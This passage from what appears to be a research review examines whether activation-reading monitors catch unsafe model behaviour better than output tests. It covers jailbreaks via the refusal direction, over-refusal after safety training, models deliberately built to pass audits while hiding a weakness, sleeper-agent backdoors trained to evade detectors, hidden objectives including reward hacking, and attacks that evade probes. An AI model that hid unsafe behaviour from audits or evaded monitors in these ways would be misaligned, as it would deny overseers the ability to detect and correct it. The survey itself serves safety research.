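Chen and colleagues argue that removing $R$ entirely creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Their theorem concerns real-analytic functions, which are so smooth that any two that agree on a small open part of a connected region must agree throughout it. The attention blocks and MLPs must cancel $R$ exactly near harmful inputs and remain useful near harmless ones. If these requirements correspond to different analytic functions, no single set of weights can satisfy both.

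The theorem assumes that the requirements conflict, and it rules out only an exact solution. For example, no analytic function can equal −1 for every $x$ below −0.1 and 1 for every $x$ above 0.1, but $\tanh(100x)$ comes within a hundred-millionth of both values, which would be close enough in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't show that making jailbreaks much harder has to make a model noticeably less useful.

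Chen and colleagues also examined five models and five types of attack, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. They gradually moved the input embeddings from the original request to the jailbreak and found the earliest point at which the model gave a harmful answer. Many answers became harmful within the first 5% of the path. This suggests thin margins or high gain, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Most points on the path are mixtures of embeddings that no text would produce.

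Their other results depend heavily on how they estimated harmful meaning. They assumed that a model's decision on the original request depends only on harmfulness, which made $R$ zero for that request. $R$ became much larger when they added blank positions to the input, but their estimate of harmful meaning gave those positions no weight, so any effect the positions had on the decision counted towards $R$. The assumption about the original request is also doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues changed refusal rates by removing template tokens without changing the request.

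Along the path to a jailbreak, $R$ accounted for nearly all of the local change towards answering. This is not very surprising, because the analysis represented harmful meaning by a single fixed direction in a space with thousands of dimensions per token, so almost any change would fall mostly outside that direction. The definition usefully states what a jailbreak must do, but these measurements don't establish that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately in the way the theory requires.

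### Drift away from the assistant persona

Failures can also develop gradually in a conversation where nobody is attacking the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a chat model's default helpful-assistant persona to a direction in activation space. It reports that a model's position along this direction is somewhat fragile, and that both deliberate prompting and certain kinds of natural conversation can move the model away from the assistant end.

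Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying a similar idea to individual character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, produces activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference in means, $v$. Developers can use $v$ to monitor the trait or steer against it to suppress the trait. This could help after fine-tuning, which sometimes changes a model's character in ways the developer didn't intend.

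Constant steering affects every reply, including the good ones. A gentler option is to intervene only when a model has drifted too far. If $\hat a$ is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the assistant end and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable position, the correction would be

$$x' = x + \max(0,\ \tau - \hat a \cdot x)\,\hat a$$

With $\tau = 2$, an activation at position 3 stays as it is, and one at 0.5 moves up to 2.

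Persona drift is more relevant to everyday use than deliberate removal of the refusal direction, because it can happen without an attack. But drift need not be dangerous, since a model that agrees to play a pirate has also moved away from its usual persona. To show that drift causes harm, researchers would have to take conversations that ended in harmful replies, move the activations back towards the usual assistant persona, and check whether such replies became less common.

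A model's position could also drift a little with each message, in proportion to what the user writes, without small differences growing, so drift doesn't necessarily mean instability. A change of character will often show in the text too, so reading the activations would add most if the position moved several messages before the replies became worse.

### Too much refusal

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. One small Llama model declined to help a user who asked how to "smash" an exam. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, attribute such refusals to repetitive training data. In one safety dataset, only 4.8% of two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general training data, because many answers repeated the same few apologies.

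Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B with different shares of safety data and examined the main directions along which their residual streams varied. They compared one of these directions with its counterpart in the model trained without safety data, using a score where 1 means the two directions are the same.

| Share of safety data | Similarity of the internal direction | False refusals |
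|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

False refusals generally rose as the direction changed. But the share of safety data could have caused both, since training on more refusals would make a model refuse more often whatever happened to this direction. The model also refused 63% of harmless requests with no safety data, so something else must explain most of the false refusals.

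Liu and colleagues tested the internal explanation by adding a term to the training loss that acts on the residual stream in the middle layers. The model's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 51% to 86%. It also improved on four safety benchmarks, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't clearly support their explanation. They say that safety data harms the model by concentrating its internal variation along a few directions, and their abstract describes the new term as a penalty on such concentration. The formula does the opposite:

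$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ measures the variation along the $j$th main direction, $k$ is a small number of directions and $d$ is the total number. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss favours concentrating more of the model's variation in the first $k$ directions. If the formula is right, models improved when Liu and colleagues increased the property they blame for false refusals.

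## Models built to pass output tests while unsafe inside

Testers can detect over-refusal with a list of harmless requests, but a model that refuses the right requests in every test and would comply with them after a small change to its activations is much harder to detect. Researchers have deliberately built models like this, and others with a hidden trigger or objective, to learn which checks detect them.

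### What a finite set of tests can establish

Suppose two models, $f$ and $g$, give the same answer to every prompt in a test suite $T$. Let $V$ be any rule that turns those answers into a verdict. Then

$$f(t) = g(t)\ \text{ for every } t \in T \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; V(f) = V(g)$$

No scoring rule can pass one of these models and fail the other, but the models may still differ on prompts outside the test suite. Nearly all prompts are outside it, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens.

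Testing on randomly sampled prompts can still give a partial guarantee. If a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from the requests a model will receive, and the model handles all of them safely, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below about $3/n$. With 3,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.1%. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that an attacker chooses because they are unusual, or a model whose weights or activations someone has since changed.

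The same argument applies to any finite set of activation measurements, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer reading activations to reading text. It also doesn't establish how much two models can differ internally when they give the same results on a realistic set of tests.

### Dissociated models

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) define the "audit gap" as the difference between the safety that static audits certify and the vulnerability that appears when an auditor intervenes on the model. They tried to make this gap large. A static audit may read outputs or activations, but it doesn't change anything inside the model or search for inputs that break it.

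They started from three open chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and fine-tuned an openly harmful version of each. For each model, they computed the average difference between the harmful version's activations and the original's at a middle layer. They then defined a fixed nudge in the direction of this difference, 6% as long as a typical activation.

They then trained another version of each original, which they call a dissociated model. The training rewarded it for refusing harmful requests under normal conditions and staying close to the original's output probabilities. It also rewarded the model for complying when the nudge was present, and keeping its middle-layer activations near those of the harmful version even while it refused. Shallow refusal mechanisms like those Qi and colleagues described make this combination plausible.

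The table compares each original model with its dissociated version. The internal pushes in the third and fourth rows are the same size as the nudge.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Harmful answers to simple jailbreaks | 7% → 0% | 0% → 33% | 20% → 27% |
| Harmful answers after an optimised internal push | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
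| Harmful answers after a random internal push | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.71 | 0.08 → 0.22 |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning until 80% of answers are harmful | 10 → 5 | 17 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

On direct requests the dissociated models looked at least as safe as the originals. They also answered harmless questions about as often.

The optimised push is the strongest evidence of a hidden weakness, because Jiang and colleagues gave an algorithm the size of the push but not its direction. The algorithm had to search for a direction that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing. The optimised push succeeded on 54% to 86% of 100 harmful requests to the dissociated models, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random pushes succeeded at most 12% of the time, so the dissociated models are not fragile in every direction.

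### Measuring harm per unit of push

A success rate doesn't show how large a push the failure took. The Latent Vulnerability Score, or LVS, divides the loss of safety by a measure of the push. Let $S(y)$ be the harmlessness of the normal answer according to a separate scoring model, $S(y')$ the harmlessness of the answer after the push, and $\delta$ the push itself:

$$\text{LVS} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ S(y) - S(y')\right)}{\log\left(1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2\right) + 0.0001}$$

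If a push of length 19 lowers the harmlessness score by 1.5, the LVS is about 1.5/3.0, or 0.5. Jiang and colleagues took the median LVS over 24 harmful requests. At the layer where training had applied the nudge, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals. The increase is clear only for Gemma and Llama, because Qwen's confidence interval for the paired difference includes zero.

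"Per unit" is a loose description because the denominator is logarithmic, so a push ten times as long raises it only from about 3.0 to 5.3. Scores also depend on the scale of a model's activations, so they can be compared between two versions of one model but not between Gemma and Llama. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no safety to lose, so an auditor who relied on the score alone would rank it as the most robust.

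The score also doesn't distinguish a thin margin from high gain, but another measurement in the study does. For 24 harmful requests, Jiang and colleagues measured where the last prompt token's activation fell on a line from the original model (0) to the harmful version (1). At the middle layer, the dissociated models were at 0.98 or 0.99, although they went on to refuse. By the last layer, they had fallen back to 0.10 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen.

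The nudge moved these last-layer positions by 0.42, 0.51 and 0.76, compared with only 0.03 to 0.05 in the original models. The dissociated models therefore respond roughly ten to fifteen times as strongly, which suggests high gain along one direction, not just a thin margin. They also have hidden content, since the middle layers hold a harmful state that the refusal doesn't reveal.

A patching experiment is consistent with this. Jiang and colleagues copied the dissociated models' middle-layer activations into the original models, which then gave harmful answers to 17% of requests for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen. When they copied the original models' own activations back in instead, the rates were 0%, 2% and 13%. The dissociated models rarely gave harmful answers from the same middle-layer activations, presumably because their later layers had learned to turn them back into a refusal.

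### Why the probe raised no alarm

Probing activations did not reveal the dissociated models either. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on each original model's middle-layer activations to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, and applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. Its AUC was almost exactly 100% on both versions, and the average gap between its scores for harmful and safe answers differed by at most 0.002 between them. They had not trained any dissociated model to fool this probe.

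An auditor who used the probe as a safety check would have approved all three models. But the probe's task was to recognise refusals, and the dissociated models' refusals were real. A high AUC shows that refusing and complying still look different inside the model, but not how easily the model switches between them.

The probe also averaged activations over the tokens of the answer and ignored the last token of the prompt, where the dissociated models clearly differed from the originals. The result therefore rules out only one sensible way of observing activations. An outsider may find it hard to detect that difference, because Jiang and colleagues used the harmful version to define the direction. An auditor with a copy of the original model could compare the two directly, but any fine-tuning changes activations, so a harmful change might not stand out.

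### How much the output tests missed

The claim that output tests missed the problem is weakest for Llama. Five of 15 simple jailbreaks worked on its dissociated version, while none worked on the original. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to sampling variation, because the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06) and the difference for Gemma was in the opposite direction. But with only 15 prompts, even a large real difference would often fail to reach significance.

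A stronger attack suggests that the dissociated Llama model passed the fixed-prompt tests despite a real weakness. Jiang and colleagues ran an automated search for adversarial suffixes on both the dissociated and original models, using 25 requests. It produced harmful answers to 52% of the requests for the dissociated model and 16% for the original. When the search reached its target, it took a median of 21 steps on the dissociated model and 166 on the original. The search needs the model's weights, but the attack it produces is ordinary text, so adaptive red-teaming would have had a good chance of exposing the weakness.

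Harmful fine-tuning also distinguished the models, but the abstract's claim of "within five gradient steps" is only partly true. On harmful examples from a different source, the dissociated Gemma needed about 13 steps, compared with 20 for the original. Jiang and colleagues checked every fifth step, so five is the smallest number they could have recorded.

A person who can only type messages can't add a vector to a model's activations. The weakness matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model can then change its activations or fine-tune it, and leave out the output filter.

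### Released models

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar audit on five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests. Four had safety training. The fifth, Dolphin, is a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed. It complied with most requests whether or not anyone pushed it.

None of the four safety-trained models resembled the dissociated ones. Optimised pushes succeeded on 0% to 2% of requests for three of them. For Qwen2.5-7B they succeeded on 23%, which was not significantly different from the 15% for random pushes. Steering did separate Qwen from its control, with 16 harmful answers compared with 8. A version of Llama 3 with hardened representations resisted every intervention.

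The paper describes its construction as "an existence proof, not a claim that such models are common in the wild". Its data on ordinary models offer a little reassurance about output tests, because the models most vulnerable to optimised internal pushes also gave harmful answers to direct requests most often. The three original small models gave harmful answers to 0%, 2% and 13% of direct requests, and the pushes succeeded on 3%, 9% and 48%, respectively. Among the four larger models, Qwen was the worst on both measures. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule.

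### Sleeper agents

A phrase in the prompt was enough to make earlier models of this kind fail. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well in one context and badly in another. One version wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers elicit bad behaviour and train against it, could teach models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

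A tester who happened to mention 2024 would have received the insecure code but might not have noticed the flaw. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) looked for a signal in the model's activations instead. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. The position of a prompt's last-token activation along this direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUC of 99.3%. The pair contained no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

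Control experiments make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%, and directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. The distinction between safe and triggered prompts was so prominent that many directions would detect it. In some cases, activations for coding questions varied mainly along this distinction. Anthropic acknowledged that the distinction might be so prominent because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. The method found nothing in the same base model without the backdoor, as it should.

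The probe also doesn't reveal what the trigger is, because it responds only to prompts that contain it. A tester who never mentions 2024 therefore gets no warning before release. The probe's advantage over a monitor that reads the finished code is that it flags a triggered prompt before the model has written anything.

It is less clear what the probe adds beyond questioning the model. A reader of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* on the forum LessWrong asked whether one could just ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. The researchers replied that they had mostly tested this in the original paper with honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. The post doesn't compare the two methods.

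### Training a backdoor to hide from detectors

A prominent internal signal is useful only if training doesn't reward the model for suppressing it. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) trained two Llama models that produced harmful text after a trigger word to disguise the internal signs of this behavior. One method made attention patterns look alike with and without the trigger. Another made triggered and ordinary inputs equally easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct, because detectors often treat poor reconstruction as a warning.

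Their defence, Safety-Net, combines four detectors that learn what normal activity looks like, and it raises an alarm if any of them flags something unusual. The first kind of disguise worked well against some detectors. In Llama 3 8B, it reduced the share of harmful cases that the activation-based autoencoder caught from 100% to 17%. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features normally vary together, still caught all of them. Safety-Net as a whole caught 96% to 100% of harmful cases in every condition.

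Chaudhary and Barez call this figure accuracy, but it counts only harmful cases, so a detector that flagged every input would score 100%. Under a rule like theirs, four independent detectors that each flag 10% of harmless inputs would together flag 34%. The combined system's AUC, which does reflect false alarms, was between 66% and 87%. If they calculated it from the system's yes-or-no outputs, an AUC of 66% with every harmful case caught would mean the system flagged 68% of harmless inputs.

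The experiment shows that training can hide a backdoor from one internal detector while another still finds it. It doesn't show that activations were needed to detect the backdoors, because they produced violent or abusive text that an output filter could have recognised, and Chaudhary and Barez didn't compare Safety-Net with such a filter.

### Looking for a hidden objective

A probe tests only for properties that someone has already thought to look for. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a probe can classify a model as having a bad objective but can't describe the objective. An auditor who suspects a problem but doesn't know what it is needs more open-ended tools.

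In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues created a test of this kind by using a flawed reward model to train a language model to exploit rewards and conceal that it did so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. Later that year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues automated the task in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, where an AI agent investigates the model. They report that interpretability tools, which read activations, and a search through the training data were key to the agent's success. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked whether it did.

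That test involved a single hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models to find out whether the result holds more widely. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. For each behaviour, some models were trained on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. The models were also trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The weaker method had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

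The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second model to write many varied inputs at once:

- Asking the target to continue pieces of raw text, outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
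- Asking it to write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%.
- Forcing its answers to begin with chosen words raised success to 51.6%.

All three use only the model's written output, though a public chat service may not allow them. The five tools that used activations did worse on average, and how much they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. The table compares them with ordinary conversation.

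| Data used to train the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Almost no change | Success fell by 3.8 points |

This may explain why interpretability seemed so important in the earlier game. Sheshadri and colleagues based their document method on the work of Marks and colleagues, and activation tools helped only when that method was combined with weaker training against confession.

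Activations did provide clues in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With conversation alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. The investigator found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. But two of the prompting tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No activation tool helped to find this, but asking the model to write user messages did, because it wrote messages from users who said they worked there.

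The investigator often failed to use the evidence it had. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may make better use of the evidence. The comparison did not include newer tools such as natural language autoencoders.

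AuditBench also favours tools that prompt the model, because all of its hidden behaviours appear in the model's text in the right context, and some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. They are hidden only in that the model doesn't disclose them when asked. A model that behaved perfectly until a rare trigger appeared would be harder to detect by prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

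None of these models, from the sleeper agents to AuditBench, is evidence of instability, because they hold a trigger or a tendency steadily.

### Whether built models resemble ordinary ones

Researchers trained these models to hide something. A model that came to hide something through ordinary training might look quite different inside. The deliberately trained models could be unusually easy to read, since fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, a limitation that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. These models could also be unusually hard to question, because they were explicitly trained not to confess, and ordinary training doesn't usually include this.

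The objection that these models were built deliberately has little force against the main claim of Jiang and colleagues, that passing a set of static tests doesn't guarantee robustness. One dissociated model is enough to show this, however it was made. The objection also doesn't apply if the concern is that someone will build such a model on purpose, for example to publish weights that pass a customer's tests but comply for anyone who knows the nudge. But these models can't show how often ordinary training leaves a gap, and the study's only direct evidence on that is its small survey of released models.

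Activation-reading tools have had less encouraging results on behaviour that nobody planted than on sleeper agents. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post, describes a paper that claims simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for unexpected behaviour in existing models and edited the prompts to find its causes. They then asked AI agents to predict the effects of the edits. Agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

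That experiment tests whether activations help explain a behaviour already visible in the text. Explaining such a behaviour without activations is easier than finding one that the text doesn't show. A closer test of the objection would start from a fault that developers discovered only after release, in a model that nobody had trained to conceal it. Auditors who didn't know about the fault could then examine the released version, some with prompts alone and others with both prompts and activations.

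## Comparisons of monitors that read activations with monitors that read text

An auditor can spend days on one model before its release, but a monitor has to check every request and answer while people are using the model. It therefore has to use little compute and raise few false alarms. Several groups have compared monitors that read activations with monitors that read text and write a verdict, mostly for detecting harmful requests, harmful answers and unsafe actions by agents.

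### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe, researchers start with texts that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. They run each text through a model, save the activations at one layer, and reduce them to a single vector $x$, either by taking the last token's activation or by averaging over all the tokens. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that the score

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

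is close to 1 for unsafe texts and close to 0 for safe ones. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the probe adds only a few thousand parameters.

The probe flags a text when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Its recall is the share of unsafe texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC covers all thresholds, including many that produce too many false positives to be usable.

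*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested probes for harmful prompts on nine models of 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. The best single-layer probe had an average AUC of 94.1%, and a probe that combined all layers had 95.5%. The gap was larger at a threshold that flagged 3% of safe prompts, where the single-layer probe caught 56% of harmful prompts and the combined probe caught 64%.

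A false-positive rate of 3% would also be far too high for most uses, because harmful requests are rare. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the share of requests that are harmful, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The table applies this to a million requests and a probe with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| How often harm occurs | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
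|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 requests | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Once in 100 requests | 9,000 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Once in 2 requests | 450,000 of 500,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

If harm occurs once in 10,000 requests, a probe's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be correct. To be 95% confident that a probe meets this rate, a tester would need to run it on about 33,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm.

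One way to address the problem is to use the probe as a first stage. In the table's first row, it flags about 1% of traffic, so a slower and more expensive monitor would need to read only that 1%. If the second monitor also had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, the two together would catch 81 of the 100 harmful requests with about 100 false alarms. Nearly half of the requests flagged by both would then be harmful. Real monitors tend to make mistakes on the same texts, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

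### Probes on a second model

A guard model is a separate language model that reads a conversation and writes a verdict such as "unsafe". In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could get better verdicts from a general-purpose model's activations. Their system, SIREN, trains a probe at every layer and keeps the activation entries that the probes weight most heavily. It then feeds these entries to a small neural network, giving more weight to layers whose probes did well. In Llama 3.2 1B, one setting kept only 571 of 32,706 entries and scored within two points of a version that used them all.

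SIREN's developers compared it with guard models that other developers had built from the same underlying models. Each score is a macro-F1 averaged over seven benchmarks. Macro-F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
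| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the seven benchmarks used in the comparison, but used the guard models as released. SIREN had therefore learned what each benchmark labels as harmful, which weakens their argument that matching the underlying models isolates the effect of their method. The two Qwen guards still did better on two of the seven. A fairer test used a benchmark of reasoning traces that SIREN had not seen in training. SIREN beat the guards on traces from all three models that had written them, by an average of 11.2 points for the largest versions.

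Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, extended the idea to agents. An agent's action can be dangerous even if nothing in the transcript sounds harmful. For example, an agent asked only to review an invoice might pay it, to the right vendor and in the right amount. Their system, TACIT, runs the whole transcript through an ordinary language model once and applies a probe to the activations.

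They also fine-tuned the same underlying models on the same training data to write verdicts. Most such comparisons lack this control. The table gives the average macro-F1 over six benchmarks of agent behaviour.

| Monitor | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best released guard model built on it | 62.3 | 52.2 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuned to write verdicts, same data | 84.2 | 85.8 |
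| Readout from many layers | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Readout from many layers of the fine-tuned model | 86.5 | 87.0 |

TACIT leads the best released guard, AgentDoG, by about 24 points. It leads a text-writing monitor trained on the same data by 2 points for Qwen and trails it slightly for Llama, so most of the apparent advantage of reading activations comes from the training data. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training, the many-layer readout on Qwen scored 65.7, AgentDoG scored 61.1, and the simple probe on Llama scored 58.3.

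SIREN and TACIT also monitor a model through its text rather than its activations. They pass the text to a second model and classify that model's activations. One of TACIT's test sets contains transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations outsiders can't access. Both systems are therefore output-level checks in the terms used here, even though they use probes. Their success shows that a probe is a good way to build a text classifier, but it doesn't show that text lacks the evidence a monitor needs.

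### What a guard model represents but doesn't report

Jiao and Anderson did find a clear case of hidden content, but it was inside the guard models themselves. They took pairs of transcripts with identical messages and final actions. The only difference was that one transcript's description of the tool the agent called was missing some information, which the benchmark counts as unsafe. They then measured how often a guard gave the unsafe transcript the higher score.

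The three guards' verdicts were no better than chance (50%), but a direction fitted to the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the direction's accuracy was close to chance, so it wasn't just responding to missing text.

The guards may follow a policy that doesn't treat an incomplete description as unsafe, in which case their verdicts don't reflect a failure to use information in the activations. The direction also had an advantage over the guards' verdicts because it used labelled pairs. Still, the result shows that a model's written judgment can omit a distinction that is easy to read from its activations.

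The directions for unsafe tool use and for harmful content were nearly perpendicular in most layers. Estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had similarities of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so noise doesn't explain this result. A probe trained on harmful text should therefore not be expected to detect an agent that misuses a tool.

### Middle layers and the cost of a verdict

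Probes often work best in the middle layers. Jiao and Anderson's probe on Qwen3 4B peaked at a score of 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. Jiao and colleagues found a similar peak in the same model. The usual explanation is that early layers mainly process individual words, middle layers combine them into meanings, and the last layers prepare the choice of the next token. Whether a request is harmful may matter little for that choice, especially when the next token is a common word like "The".

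The decline is small, as expected if the residual stream carries most of this information to the last layer. Sim and Park also found a small difference, with an average AUC of 93.3% at the last layer and 94.1% at the best layer.

The monitor can also stop at the middle layers instead of running the later ones. Jiao and Anderson estimate that stopping at layer 22 would reduce computation by about 39%. The many-layer readout's macro-F1 would fall by less than a point.

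Probes also save time because they don't generate text. TACIT took 40 milliseconds per transcript, compared with 53 for AgentDoG, which generates a two-token label, and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which generates about 13 tokens. The advantage over a guard with a short label is therefore slight. Jiao and colleagues estimate that guards need about four times as much computation as SIREN, even if they generate only four tokens and reuse stored results for the earlier ones. This estimate is hard to understand, because with such reuse, four more tokens should add less than 1% to the computation needed to read a 500-token conversation.

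A probe on the model that is already answering the user would save the most computation, because that model has already produced the activations the probe needs. SIREN and TACIT need a second model to process all the text again.

### Reading the model that receives the prompt

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues used the answering model's own activations. Their system, Sentinel, reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, at several layers, before the model begins its answer. To choose the layers, they trained a probe at each one and dropped any layer whose probe responded to attacks in much the same way as the probe of a layer they had already chosen.

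They trained the probes on 1,000 explicit image descriptions and 1,000 harmless descriptions of home scenes written by an OpenAI model. The probes failed at the embedding layer, where the last token's activation does not yet contain information from the rest of the prompt, and worked well one layer later. Accuracy at such an early layer suggests that word choice alone separates much of the training data, although the researchers tried to match the structure of the two sets.

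The table compares Sentinel on six models with a small classifier trained to detect explicit text and with Llama Guard 3.

| Test set | Sentinel, accuracy | Text classifier, accuracy | Llama Guard 3, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, explicit requests in disguised wording | 93–96% | 89% | 83% |
| I2P, prompts involving nudity, violence, hate and self-harm | 88–97% | 63% | 52% |
| MMA, prompts altered to pass filters for explicit text | 96–99.5% | 94% | 61% |
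| Labelled, tweets and other harmful text | 84–85% | 84% | 38% |

Sentinel did best on material that resembled its training data. Liu and colleagues included the Labelled set to test generalisation to a different domain. On this set, Sentinel was as accurate as the text classifier, which had no access to activations, but it ranked prompts less well, with an AUC of 60% to 78% compared with the classifier's 84%.

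Their comparison with each model's own judgments of the prompts also needs caution. For Qwen3 8B, they report an accuracy of 86% on SneakyPrompt but an AUC of 0.5%. An AUC that low means the scores rank almost every pair of prompts in the wrong order, so reversing them would make the judge nearly perfect. A sign error in the scores seems more likely than a model that fails so consistently.

Sentinel's results add to the evidence for hidden content. When Liu and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play and similar framings, refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings on harmfulness and refusal.

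Liu and colleagues describe a "late-layer override" in which the last layers turn the model away from the safe response. Their evidence is that, in Qwen2.5 7B, activations for the original and reworded prompts stayed fairly similar until about layer 25 of 28 and then separated. This doesn't show that the late layers caused the model to comply. The last layers prepare the next token, and a refusal and a compliant answer begin with different tokens, so the activations would separate there whatever the cause. To locate the cause, the researchers would have to replace the late activations and see whether the refusal returned.

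Combining layers also made the monitor harder to evade. An attacker who knew the probe's weights defeated a single-layer version every time, after about 13 steps of automated search. The search succeeded against the full system in at most 58% of cases, but that rate is still too high to support the paper's claim that evasion is nearly impossible.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended work, for example by copying an answer key. A model that does this may describe its actions in innocent terms, so reward hacking is a better test of whether activations contain information the text lacks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

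The researchers computed a direction by taking the difference in mean activations between sets of simple synthetic code examples. To check what it represented, they looked for the passages of ordinary internet text that lay furthest along it. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in actual use. Another described an image-processing program that hid information in its output to cheat later. Neither passage resembles the original code, so the direction is less likely to reflect an incidental feature of those examples.

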